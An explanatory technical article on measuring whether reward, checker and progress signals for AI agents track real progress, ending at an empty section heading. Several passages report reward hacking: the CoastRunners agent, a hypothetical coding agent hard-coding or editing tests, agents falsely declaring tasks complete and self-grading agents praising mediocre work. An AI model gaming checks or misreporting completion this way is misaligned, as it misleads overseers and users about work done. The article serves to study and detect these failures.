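# Whether Reward and Progress Signals for AI Agents Track Real Task Progress

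## Reward signals, progress signals and the goals they stand for

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, observing the result of each action before choosing the next. A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands, while a robot takes in camera images and moves its joints. Developers can seldom measure the goal itself at every step, so they use substitute numbers to train agents, choose between their attempts and decide when to stop them. Such a number may be the share of software tests that pass, a score from a second model, or the agent's own estimate that the job is 60 per cent done. Developers need evidence to establish whether the number rises when, and only when, the work advances, and the answer can differ between uses of the same number.

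The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving a score. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, defines it for agents built on large language models (LLMs). The state is the history of observations and actions so far. The policy, usually a neural network, is the agent's rule for choosing its next action in a given state. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt's observations, actions and results, in order. A reward is a number attached to a step or to a whole attempt. The return is the sum of an attempt's rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

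The designer's wishes enter this procedure only through the reward. The true objective is what the designer wants achieved, whether or not anyone can measure it directly, and a proxy reward is the measurable score that takes its place. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early and much-cited case in which the two diverged. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most people try to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race and trained an agent on it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) later described the targets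 as a shaping reward, a bonus given on the way to the goal, which changed which policy was best. Shaping rewards can do this unless they are potential-based, meaning equal to the discounted change in a score of the state.

### A coding agent with ten features to build

Suppose that a coding agent has to make ten specified features of an application work. The true objective is that all ten work for the people who use it. Four signals are at hand:

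- the share of visible tests that pass, one test per feature, in a folder that the agent can read and edit;
- the percentage complete that the agent states when asked;
- the number of commits, the saved sets of changes in the project's history;
- a hidden test suite, which the agent never sees and which the developers run once, at the end.

In an engineering post of March 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described using three agents to build a tool for making retro video games. From a one-sentence request, the first agent wrote a specification of 16 features, and the second built them in ten rounds while the third clicked through the running application and filed bugs. A single agent given the same request produced an application that looked about right at first, but the game did not work because characters appeared on the screen and did not respond to input. The post's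 author also found that agents asked to grade their own work confidently praised it even when a person could see that it was mediocre. A separate tester did better, but only after several rounds of correction. In early runs, it found real faults, then persuaded itself to dismiss them and approved the work.

The hidden suite in the ten-feature job yields an outcome reward, a score for the end result of an attempt. The simplest outcome reward is 1 if a checker accepts the attempt and 0 if it rejects it. The checker, also called a "verifier" in the literature, can be a program or a model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such rewards as easy to obtain wherever a checker exists, but sparse, because they don't show which step led to success or failure. A process reward model gives denser feedback by scoring individual steps, but it is itself a learned model, and *VeriGate*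 (2026) warns that it can be biased, badly calibrated and open to exploitation.

"Process reward" covers at least two different quantities. Choudhury uses it to mean the expected return after a given action. If the only reward is for success at the end, and leaving discounting aside, this estimates the chance that the attempt will succeed. He computes it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns of all attempts that passed through the same state and action. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead uses a rubric to score how well the agent carried out each part of the task, regardless of the outcome. Under this second definition, the process score and the outcome can rightly differ, as when an agent does everything properly but meets an obstacle outside its control.

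A progress signal is a score given during the task that is meant to show how much of it the agent has accomplished. If nine of ten required features work and the tenth is impossible, progress is 90 per cent but the chance of success is zero. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the forms that progress signals take in robotics: a score for the current state, the change between two states, a ranking of states or attempts, or a program that computes the reward. They stress that progress depends on what happened earlier in the task. When a robot must pick up several objects in turn, the first pick and the second can look almost the same on camera, so a model that sees only the current image may give both the same score.

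### What developers use a signal for

Training is the most demanding use of a reward signal, because whatever raises the reward in one round becomes more frequent in the next. In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents at the Chinese company Xiaomi by letting the agent attempt each task 16 times and running tests on the results.

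An agent can also use a signal to choose among candidate responses without changing its policy. Choudhury had a 3-billion-parameter language model play text games about household chores. At each turn the model proposed 16 possible responses, and the agent carried out the one that a process reward model scored highest. After one round of training, this raised the success rate from 73.9 to 84.3 per cent. This method only requires the scores to rank candidates for the same task correctly, so it does no harm if they are all too high by the same amount.

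The same score could be useless for deciding when to stop, because that decision needs a fixed point at which the work is done. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) documents that many agent frameworks leave the decision partly to the model's own report. In one of the paper's simulated telecom cases, the task required a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the agent declared the task complete and the software around it stopped the run.

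The remaining use is to inform a supervisor, a person or program that watches the run and may step in. Zhang and colleagues list online monitoring and recovery from failure among the purposes of progress signals. A supervisor of the ten-feature job needs to know if the agent has made no progress for an hour, or if it broke the third feature while building the sixth, and a pass-or-fail result at the end comes too late.

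A signal's success in one use is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in another. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward may improve a policy without tracking progress accurately, and that an accurate progress estimator may still be too sparse, noisy or resource-intensive to control a robot.

### How a reward changes the policy

In reinforcement learning for language models, the current policy makes several attempts at a task, a checker or reward model scores them, and an update to the network makes the actions of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse ones less probable. "Better" needs a point of comparison. Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the first, to predict the return from each state. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the other attempts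 at the same task. The result is the group-relative advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \varepsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. The original formula has no ε. Later versions, such as the one in *A^2Agent* (2026), add this tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards are equal.

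In this example, an agent makes four attempts at the ten-feature job. In attempt A, it builds three features properly and, for six more, writes code that just returns the outputs the visible tests expect. Attempts B and C each have five working features, and attempt D has one. The table shows each attempt's advantage under two rewards: the share of visible tests that pass and the share of features that pass the hidden suite.

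| Attempt | Visible tests | Advantage | Hidden suite | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +1.41 | 0.3 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.5 | +0.90 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.5 | +0.90 |
| D | 0.1 | −1.41 | 0.1 | −1.51 |

With the visible tests, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.283, so attempt A's advantage is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.283 = 1.41. The update reinforces only attempt A, which makes the policy more likely to tailor code to the tests. With the hidden suite, A's advantage is negative and the update reinforces B and C. Only A's reward differs between the two columns, so one false result changed which attempts were reinforced.

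Dividing by the standard deviation can make this worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it enlarges the advantages for questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong. With pass-or-fail rewards and 16 attempts, a passing attempt has an advantage of 1.00 if eight pass and 3.87 if it is the only one. If that single pass is a false positive, meaning a failed attempt that the checker accepted, it gets the largest possible advantage. Dong and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide, which makes the two advantages 0.50 and 0.94.

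In the basic method, every step of an attempt gets the same advantage. A wasted hour in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as the edit that solved the problem, and *A^2Agent* gives this as a reason to compare individual actions as well. *DeepSeekMath* already included a variant with step scores, in which each token (unit of text) receives the sum of the normalised scores of the current step and all later ones. That variant assigns credit more finely, but each step score is another possible source of error.

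### Two ways a signal can fail

A signal is uninformative if it does not vary with the state of the task, and it is easy to raise without progress if it varies with things the agent can change with little effort. The commit count in the running example has both faults. Suppose five features work after two hours, and the agent spends the third hour making no progress on the sixth. The count still climbs from 11 to 18, and the agent could double it just by splitting each change into two commits.

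Suppose the developers instead score the hidden suite as all or nothing, giving 1 if all ten features pass and 0 otherwise. An attempt with no working features and an attempt with nine both score 0, so the signal doesn't show how far the agent has got until the job is finished. Yet the agent cannot raise the score with little real work, provided that the suite tests the features well and stays out of the agent's reach. A constant reward is the extreme case. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks one policy above another while the true objective ranks them the other way round. A constant reward ranks no policy above any other, so it is unhackable in this sense, but the paper's theorems imply that few useful proxies are.

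The visible tests have the opposite fault. As long as the agent simply builds features, a supervisor could rely on the share of tests that pass, because it follows the number of features that work. It is 50 per cent after two hours and stays there through the wasted third hour. But the agent can also read the tests and write code only to pass them, or edit the tests themselves, and the share then rises to 100 per cent with five features still missing. The points in CoastRunners may well have been this kind of signal, since a player who was racing would collect the targets along the route.

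Choudhury's experiments show both parts of this pattern. Process reward models trained on 10,000 attempts were informative enough to pick better actions, as the gain from 73.9 to 84.3 per cent shows. When he trained a policy against such a model for longer, the score on validation data kept rising, but after 400 training steps the success rate began to fall, dropping from 82 to 70 per cent. He also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping that disagreement between them would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose together.

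The agent's stated percentage is the easiest signal to raise, since writing "100 per cent" takes no more effort than writing "50 per cent". Whether it is also uninformative depends on the agent. A signal that is easy to raise becomes misleading when something favours the higher figure, such as a reward for reporting completion. Without such pressure, it may stay accurate for a long time, and records of past attempts will then look reassuring because no agent in them had a reason to exploit it. Records can show that a signal is uninformative, but finding out whether it is easy to raise requires holding the state of the task fixed, changing what the agent could easily change, and seeing whether the score moves.

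Whether either fault matters depends on what the signal is for. The all-or-nothing test suite is useless for following the work, but it may be a good basis for accepting the finished application. Even then, it can miss differences between solutions. Dong and colleagues started from the observation that two solutions can pass the same tests while one makes a focused repair and the other changes code that nobody asked the agent to touch. That difference matters to a developer who has to maintain the code, but not to one who wants only working features.

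## Deciding what the signal must distinguish and how to measure it

Before measuring a signal, a developer has to decide what it must distinguish. That choice depends on the signal's purpose and determines which measure to use.

| Difference | Typical use | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | Accepting attempts, outcome rewards | Error rates, Youden's J |
| Better or worse attempt at one task | Choosing a candidate, group-relative training | Pairwise accuracy, rank correlation |
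| Step forward or step back | Supervising a run | Pairwise accuracy and rank correlation between moments of one attempt |
| Finished or unfinished | Stopping a run | Error rates per check |

All of these measures compare the signal with a trusted measure, which is a more reliable measurement of the true objective that takes more resources to obtain. Research papers often call it an oracle. In the ten-feature job, the trusted measure could be the hidden test suite or a person who tries out each feature.

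### Success or failure

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of checkers that supply rewards to language models. They define the false-positive rate as the share of failed attempts that the checker accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of successful attempts that it rejects. Youden's J combines the two:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

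J equals the acceptance rate among successes minus the acceptance rate among failures. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts everything or decides by coin toss, and negative for one that accepts failures at a higher rate than successes.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed. The checker accepts 36 of the successes and 12 of the 60 failures. Its false-negative rate is 4/40 = 0.10, its false-positive rate is 12/60 = 0.20, and J is 0.70. Of the 48 attempts it accepts, 36 (75 per cent) are successes.

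Now suppose that the tasks get harder, so that only 5 attempts in 100 succeed, while the error rates stay the same. On average the checker accepts 4.5 of the 5 successes and 19 of the 95 failures. J is still 0.70, but only about 19 per cent of the accepted attempts are real successes. Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

$$\frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} \times \frac{1 - \text{false-negative rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

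The last factor is 0.90/0.20 = 4.5 in both cases. It turns odds of 40 to 60 into 3 to 1, but odds of 5 to 95 into roughly 1 to 4. The same checker's acceptances are therefore far less trustworthy on hard tasks, where there are many more failures to accept by mistake. To bring the share of real successes among acceptances back to 75 per cent, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 20 to about 1.6 per cent. Plain accuracy is misleading here, since on the hard tasks this checker is right only 80.5 per cent of the time, while a program that rejects everything is right 95 per cent of the time.

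Developers should report both error rates beside J, because checkers with similar values of J can differ greatly in how often they are right when they accept an attempt. In results that Gupta and Joshi collected, a language model checking answers on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 had a false-positive rate of 33.6 per cent and a false-negative rate of 16.2 per cent, so its J was about 0.50. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM, tested on other data with artificially corrupted wrong answers, had rates of 2.0 and 39.2 per cent, for a J of about 0.59. If 5 per cent of attempts succeeded and these rates held, about 12 per cent of the attempts the first checker accepted would be successes, compared with about 62 per cent for the second.

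These error rates may change with the difficulty of the task and the strength of the agent. One checker in the survey rejected 0.6 per cent of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0 per cent of correct answers to the hardest quarter. The share of wrong answers it rejected also fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the model producing them got stronger. It is safer to measure error rates separately for easy and hard tasks, using attempts by the agent that the checker will judge. Small samples also make the estimates less certain. With 40 successes and 60 failures, an approximate 95 per cent interval for a J of 0.70 runs from 0.56 to 0.84.

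The same error rates measure how well a signal tells finished work from unfinished work, but a stopping rule applies its check many times in a run. If a check wrongly reports completion 2 per cent of the time, its errors are independent, and the software runs it 50 times before the work is done, the chance of at least one false stop is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64 per cent. A check that makes the same mistake whenever it sees the same state would produce fewer false stops overall, but it would repeat them on every retry.

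### Better or worse, and compared with what

The simplest measure for comparing attempts is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the signal gives the better attempt the higher score. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, is the share of pairs that the signal orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. Without ties, a pairwise accuracy of 75 per cent corresponds to a τ of 0.5. Pearson's correlation r measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so it also depends on the size of the differences.

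The choice of pairs matters as much as the choice of formula. In this example, an agent makes four attempts at an easy ten-feature job and four at a hard one, and a judge model scores each attempt out of ten.

| Job | Working features | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 9 |
| Easy | 9 | 7 |
| Easy | 7 | 9 |
| Easy | 7 | 7 |
| Hard | 3 | 3 |
| Hard | 3 | 1 |
| Hard | 1 | 3 |
| Hard | 1 | 1 |

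Over all eight attempts, r is 0.90, but subtracting each job's mean from both columns reduces it to zero. The judge's scores show which job is easy but not which attempts at that job are better. A developer who used them to pick the best of the four easy attempts would have to choose at random between the two that scored 9, and would get eight working features on average, the same as from picking any of the four at random. But if the developer wanted to keep the best four of all eight attempts, the scores would select the four easy ones, and no other choice of four has more working features.

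Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this in real data. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scored response achieved only 21 per cent of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 per cent of the variance in the reference scores.

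Ties were another cause. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so it often gave two responses to the same prompt the same score. When the scores differed, the judge agreed with the reference on 67.6 per cent of pairs, but counting each tie as half right brought this down to 55.2 per cent. Landesberg then had the model compare two responses directly. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent and the captured improvement rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. Some of that gain came from 500 very easy pairs in the set, and the advantage of direct comparison was less consistent with four candidates. Leaving ties out of pairwise accuracy can make a judge look much more useful than it is.

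Within-task figures are the right ones for choosing among candidates for the same task. They also matter most for group-relative training, because subtracting the group's mean reward removes whatever all attempts at a task have in common. Across-task figures matter when one decision covers many tasks, such as filtering a mixed pool of attempts for training data or choosing which finished jobs a person should recheck.

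A signal can also rank responses to the same task well but compare responses to different tasks poorly. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled responses to 378 prompts, four per prompt, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and used reward models to select the highest-scoring 30 per cent. With the raw scores of six reward models, the selected responses had mean ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for random selection. Subtracting from each score the model's mean score for the other responses to the same prompt left every within-prompt ranking unchanged but lowered the mean rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. In a separate training experiment, the reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy within prompts (76.1 per cent, against 75.3) selected responses that people had rated 0.118 points lower.

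To tell whether a signal distinguishes steps forward from steps back, we compare moments within a single attempt, so the confounder is time rather than task difficulty. The number of commits and the number of working features both tend to grow during a run, so they correlate even if the commits made in a given hour are unrelated to the progress made in that hour. Comparing the change in the signal with the change in working features over each interval avoids this problem. Value-order correlation, which compares a signal's values with their order in time, suits only records in which the agent advances steadily.

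### Mutual information

Correlation and J look for a relation in one direction. Mutual information picks up dependence of any shape, and measures how much the signal's value reduces uncertainty about the true state on average. For a signal $S$ and a true state $T$, it is

$$I(S;T) = \sum_{s,t} p(s,t)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s,t)}{p(s)\,p(t)}$$

Mutual information is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It is zero only if the signal and the state are statistically independent, meaning the signal carries no information about the state.

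For the checker in the first example, with 40 successes in 100 attempts, the uncertainty about success is 0.97 bits before the verdict, and the verdict removes 0.38 bits. With 5 successes in 100, the initial uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, and the verdict removes 0.08. J is 0.70 in both cases because it depends only on the checker, whereas mutual information also depends on the share of attempts that succeed. In the table of eight attempts, the judge's score provides one bit of information about the number of working features, but only because it shows which job is easy. Once the job is known, the score provides no further information about that number.

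Mutual information does not show the direction of a relationship. A checker that accepts every failure and rejects every success has a J of −1, yet its mutual information is as high as a perfect checker's. Estimates also tend to be too high in small samples, because chance patterns count as information. Shuffling the true labels and recomputing the estimate gives a baseline for comparison. Mutual information is most useful as a first screen, particularly for signals with many levels or an irregular relation to progress. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) uses "informativeness" for a different property, which concerns how quickly a reward helps a particular learner improve.

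### Comparing reward functions without training

If the true objective is also available as a reward function, a developer can compare it directly with the proxy. The usual alternative is to train a policy on the proxy and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead, because training can fail even when the reward is right, or succeed when it is wrong. For example, if a user prefers A to B to C but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A. The error shows only when A becomes unreachable and the agent chooses C.

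Comparing the raw numbers won't do either, since very different rewards can favour the same behaviour. EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, first removes potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the best policy. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, it replaces the reward $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

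Here $A$, $S$ and $S'$ are random actions and states from distributions that the developer chooses. Any shaping bonus in the first term cancels against the averages. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of moves, called the coverage distribution. It then converts $\rho$ into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. EPIC is designed to ignore shaping, positive rescaling and added constants.

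The measured distance between two rewards depends heavily on the coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues showed this in a simulated maze with a reward called Mirage, designed to have a misleadingly small distance from the true one. Mirage matched the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gave more reward than the real goal did. Measured on random movements, which rarely reached that spot, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, while a reward learned by regression was 0.036 away. But policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, against −5.5 for the regression reward. On a mixture of random and expert movements, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397 and the regression reward's fell to 0.026. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible moves.

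EPIC's averages also include moves that the environment doesn't allow. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises this because a learned reward is inaccurate on inputs unlike its training data. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, took the environment's actual transitions into account in a family of distances. Besides shaping and scale, a STARC distance ignores how an action's reward divides among the states it may lead to, as long as the expected reward is the same. The method converts each reward to a standard form, divides it by its size and measures the distance between the results. One standard form is

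$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under any fixed policy $\pi$, and $S'$ follows the environment's real transitions. For finite environments, Skalse and colleagues proved that the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. They also proved an upper bound on the harm. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy under the true reward $R_1$ (unrelated to Youden's J). If the proxy $R_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

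$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. A matching lower bound on the worst case means that a large distance is also a real warning. EPIC lacks this property and can be above zero for two rewards that order all policies identically. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance could give a lower bound for every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, for example, all policies are equally good and no reward can do harm. The two results are compatible, because STARC fixes one environment in advance. STARC is therefore the better choice when the developer knows where the agent will work, and EPIC has the advantage when the environment may change.

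In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from following the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a larger simulation with continuous states, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. They estimated a distance of about 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy, although the exact value is 0, and 1.71 between the true reward and its reverse. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, but their absolute values could not show whether any of the rewards was good enough.

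Both methods need a true reward that a program can evaluate, which developers of coding agents seldom have. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace it with a person's ranking of trajectories. Their trajectory alignment coefficient is a form of Kendall's τ that allows for ties:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

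$P$ counts the pairs that the person's ranking and the reward's returns put in the same order, and $Q$ counts those they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ those tied only in the person's ranking. In one of the paper's examples, a reward for a self-driving car gives safe driving 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Driving that is safe nine times in ten and otherwise ends in a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the person had ranked only the three certain outcomes, the coefficient would have been 1 and the flaw would have gone unnoticed. Lowering the reward for a crash to −100 gives the risky option an expected return of −1, so the reward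 then ranks it below staying parked, as the person does.

The coefficient ignores rescaling, shaping and the size of the differences between returns. It is guaranteed to ignore shaping only if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states, so for a coding agent each pair should compare attempts at the same task from the same version of the code. Its result also holds only for behaviour like that in the ranked trajectories. An ordinary correlation between proxy and true reward has the same limit, so *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines the correlation relative to a stated base policy.

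It is less clear how many rankings are enough. In a small grid world, Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 varied trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. When 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards, they picked the one that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient and 93 per cent with it. However, the ranking in that study came from the task's own score, so it lacked the inconsistency of human judgement. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on agents for a racing game, tested the coefficient against a set of 400 preferences. The coefficient predicted which trained agents people would prefer only once the set was large enough, and the project's main experiments had collected just 10 preferences per round, for at most four rounds.

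### Obtaining a trusted measure

For most agents, the practical trusted measure is to have people carefully check a sample of attempts. They should not see the signal's score, and the sample needs to include rejected attempts as well as accepted ones. Checking only accepted attempts shows what share of them are real successes, but not what share of all failures the signal accepts or what share of all successes it rejects.

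Examining only a sample of the attempts can save work if the results are weighted to account for the sampling. In the earlier example, the checker accepted 48 of 100 attempts and rejected 52. Suppose that people examine all 48 accepted attempts and a random 13 of the rejected ones, and find 36 successes in the first group and 1 in the second. Each rejected attempt in the sample represents four, so the estimate is 4 successes and 48 failures among the rejected. This gives the correct false-negative rate of 10 per cent and false-positive rate of 20 per cent. Without the weights, the rates would appear to be 3 and 50 per cent. The estimate is still fragile, since finding 2 successes among the 13 would have raised the false-negative rate to 18 per cent.

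Trusted measures also need checking. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11 per cent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and in about 20 per cent of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of judgements on individual steps of mathematical reasoning. Asking another model for a second opinion may add little, because the models' opinions are not independent. One study in their survey found that nine leading judge models together were equivalent to about two independent votes.

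Often only part of the true objective is measurable. If the hidden suite covers six of the ten features, an attempt that fails the suite has failed the task, but one that passes may still fail on the other four features. The suite still gives a minimum number of false positives, which is 8 if 8 of the 48 accepted attempts fail it. When the true reward is available but impractical to query often, Gleave and colleagues suggest querying it a limited number of times to build a stand-in, then comparing other rewards with the stand-in. Because EPIC distance obeys the triangle inequality, a reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward. The developer must still establish how large that last distance is, on states that cover what the agent may do.

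Without a trusted measure, a developer can still test whether a signal is internally consistent. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) does this for rubrics, lists of criteria by which a judge scores each attempt. It randomly splits a task's criteria into two halves, ranks the attempts by each half, and averages Kendall's τ between the two rankings over many splits. If all attempts tie in both halves, the result counts as zero. A low value shows that the ranking depends on which criteria happened to be in the rubric, but a high value is much weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because both halves may reward the same irrelevant quality, such as a confident tone.

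## Testing progress estimates on recorded successes and failures

A developer can use recorded trajectories and a trusted measure of progress to test a progress estimator before any agent depends on it. The estimator scores each moment of each recording, and the developer compares those scores with what the agent had achieved by then. This works for any estimator outside the agent, but an agent's own statements about its progress need further tests.

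### How the main estimators work

The most transparent estimators count subgoals. *AgentBoard* (2024), a benchmark for language-model agents, divides many of its tasks into intermediate goals that a program can check. Its progress rate is the highest share of these goals that the agent has met at any one time so far. Suppose the agent in the ten-feature job gets five features working and then breaks two. With one subgoal per feature, its progress rate stays at 50 per cent although only three features now work. Taking the highest value so far hides setbacks and causes other problems when developers use it as a reward. Reporting the current share as well would show the drop to 30 per cent.

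Where no program can check the subgoals, developers often give a judge model the transcript of an attempt and ask whether the agent succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tests such judges against expert labels of success, side effects and repetitive actions in recordings of web agents. It also found that the rule-based checks in common web benchmarks tend to understate how often agents succeed. Developers can get a progress curve by running a judge on longer and longer portions of the transcript. Transcripts usually include the agent's account of its work, so a judge may wrongly conclude from a confident closing message that the task is finished.

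For robots, most recent estimators are vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Generative Value Learning (GVL) gives such a model the frames of a video in shuffled order and asks what percentage of the task is complete in each. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, argue that open models do badly at this because they are poor at writing precise numbers, even when they understand the video. Their method avoids numbers. It gives the model the first $t$ frames with the statement that the video shows a robot completing the task, and reads off the probability that the model's next word is "True":

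$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{frames } 1 \text{ to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

Chen and colleagues rescale the scores in each recording to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the range. Every rescaled curve therefore reaches 1, even if the robot failed, and computing the curve requires the complete recording. For these reasons, they use rescaling only to study the shape of a curve, and they use the unscaled probabilities to compare successes with failures.

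In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to give one score for a whole video. A score of 1 means no change relevant to the goal, 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and 5 means the final state satisfies every requirement.

### Value-order correlation and the clock

Researchers often compare video estimators by value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the estimated progress and time. For $n$ values $v_1, \dots, v_n$ without ties, it is

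$$\mathrm{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mathrm{rank}(v_t) - t)^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

VOC is 1 if every value is higher than the one before it, and −1 if every value is lower. On 497 successful recordings of 113 tasks, Chen and colleagues report a mean VOC of 0.94 for TOPReward and 0.32 for GVL when both methods use the open model Qwen3-VL-8B.

VOC needs no progress labels because it uses elapsed time as the ground truth. This means that a clock, an estimator that ignores the video and returns the elapsed time, gets a perfect score on every recording. In the following example, two recordings show a robot that has to put a cup on a shelf and drops it between the third and fourth moments. The robot picks the cup up again and finishes in one recording, but never recovers in the other.

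| Moment | True progress with recovery | True progress in the failure | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 5 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| 6 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

The clock's VOC is 1 in both recordings. A perfect estimator, which always returns the true progress, would have a VOC of 0.71 in the first and 0.03 in the second, so VOC ranks the clock above it. Mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between estimated and true progress, ranks them correctly. The perfect estimator's error is 0 in both recordings, while the clock's is 17.5 points in the recording with the recovery and 37.5 points in the recording of the failure.

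GVL shuffles the frames, which makes it harder for a model to base its progress estimates on the order of the images alone. To measure how much the order matters, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, ran GVL with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on shuffled frames, and again with nearly the same frames and prompt in chronological order. On expert recordings, VOC was between 0.43 and 0.61 with shuffled frames and about 0.98 in chronological order.

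The ordered versions were still poor at finding setbacks. Zhai and colleagues ranked the transitions between neighbouring labelled moments by how far the estimate fell, then computed the average precision, which is 100 per cent if all real declines come first. Average precision rose from 9–11 per cent with shuffled frames to 16–22 per cent with ordered ones. A random ranking would score roughly the share of declines among all transitions. Several weak estimators scored 9 or 10 per cent, so the shuffled versions were probably close to chance. Frame order carries information about what has already happened, and ordering the frames lowered GPT-5.5's mean error on recordings with setbacks from about 26 to about 15 points. VOC cannot separate this benefit from an estimator's simple reliance on time.

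A clock's VOC cannot distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, because it is the same for every attempt. Chen and colleagues tested how well different scores separated 150 successes from 129 failures. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure. GVL's VOC reached 0.73, and a score based on TOPReward's probabilities reached 0.94. A clock's VOC would get 0.5, the same as guessing.

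They also paired 150 successful videos with instructions from other tasks. The mean log-probability of "True" fell from −1.68 with the right instruction to −5.04 with a wrong one, or from a typical probability of about 19 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. An estimator that tracked only elapsed time would have given the same output for both instructions. This test needs no new recordings, and it shows whether an estimator takes the task into account at all.

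### The recordings that the test set needs

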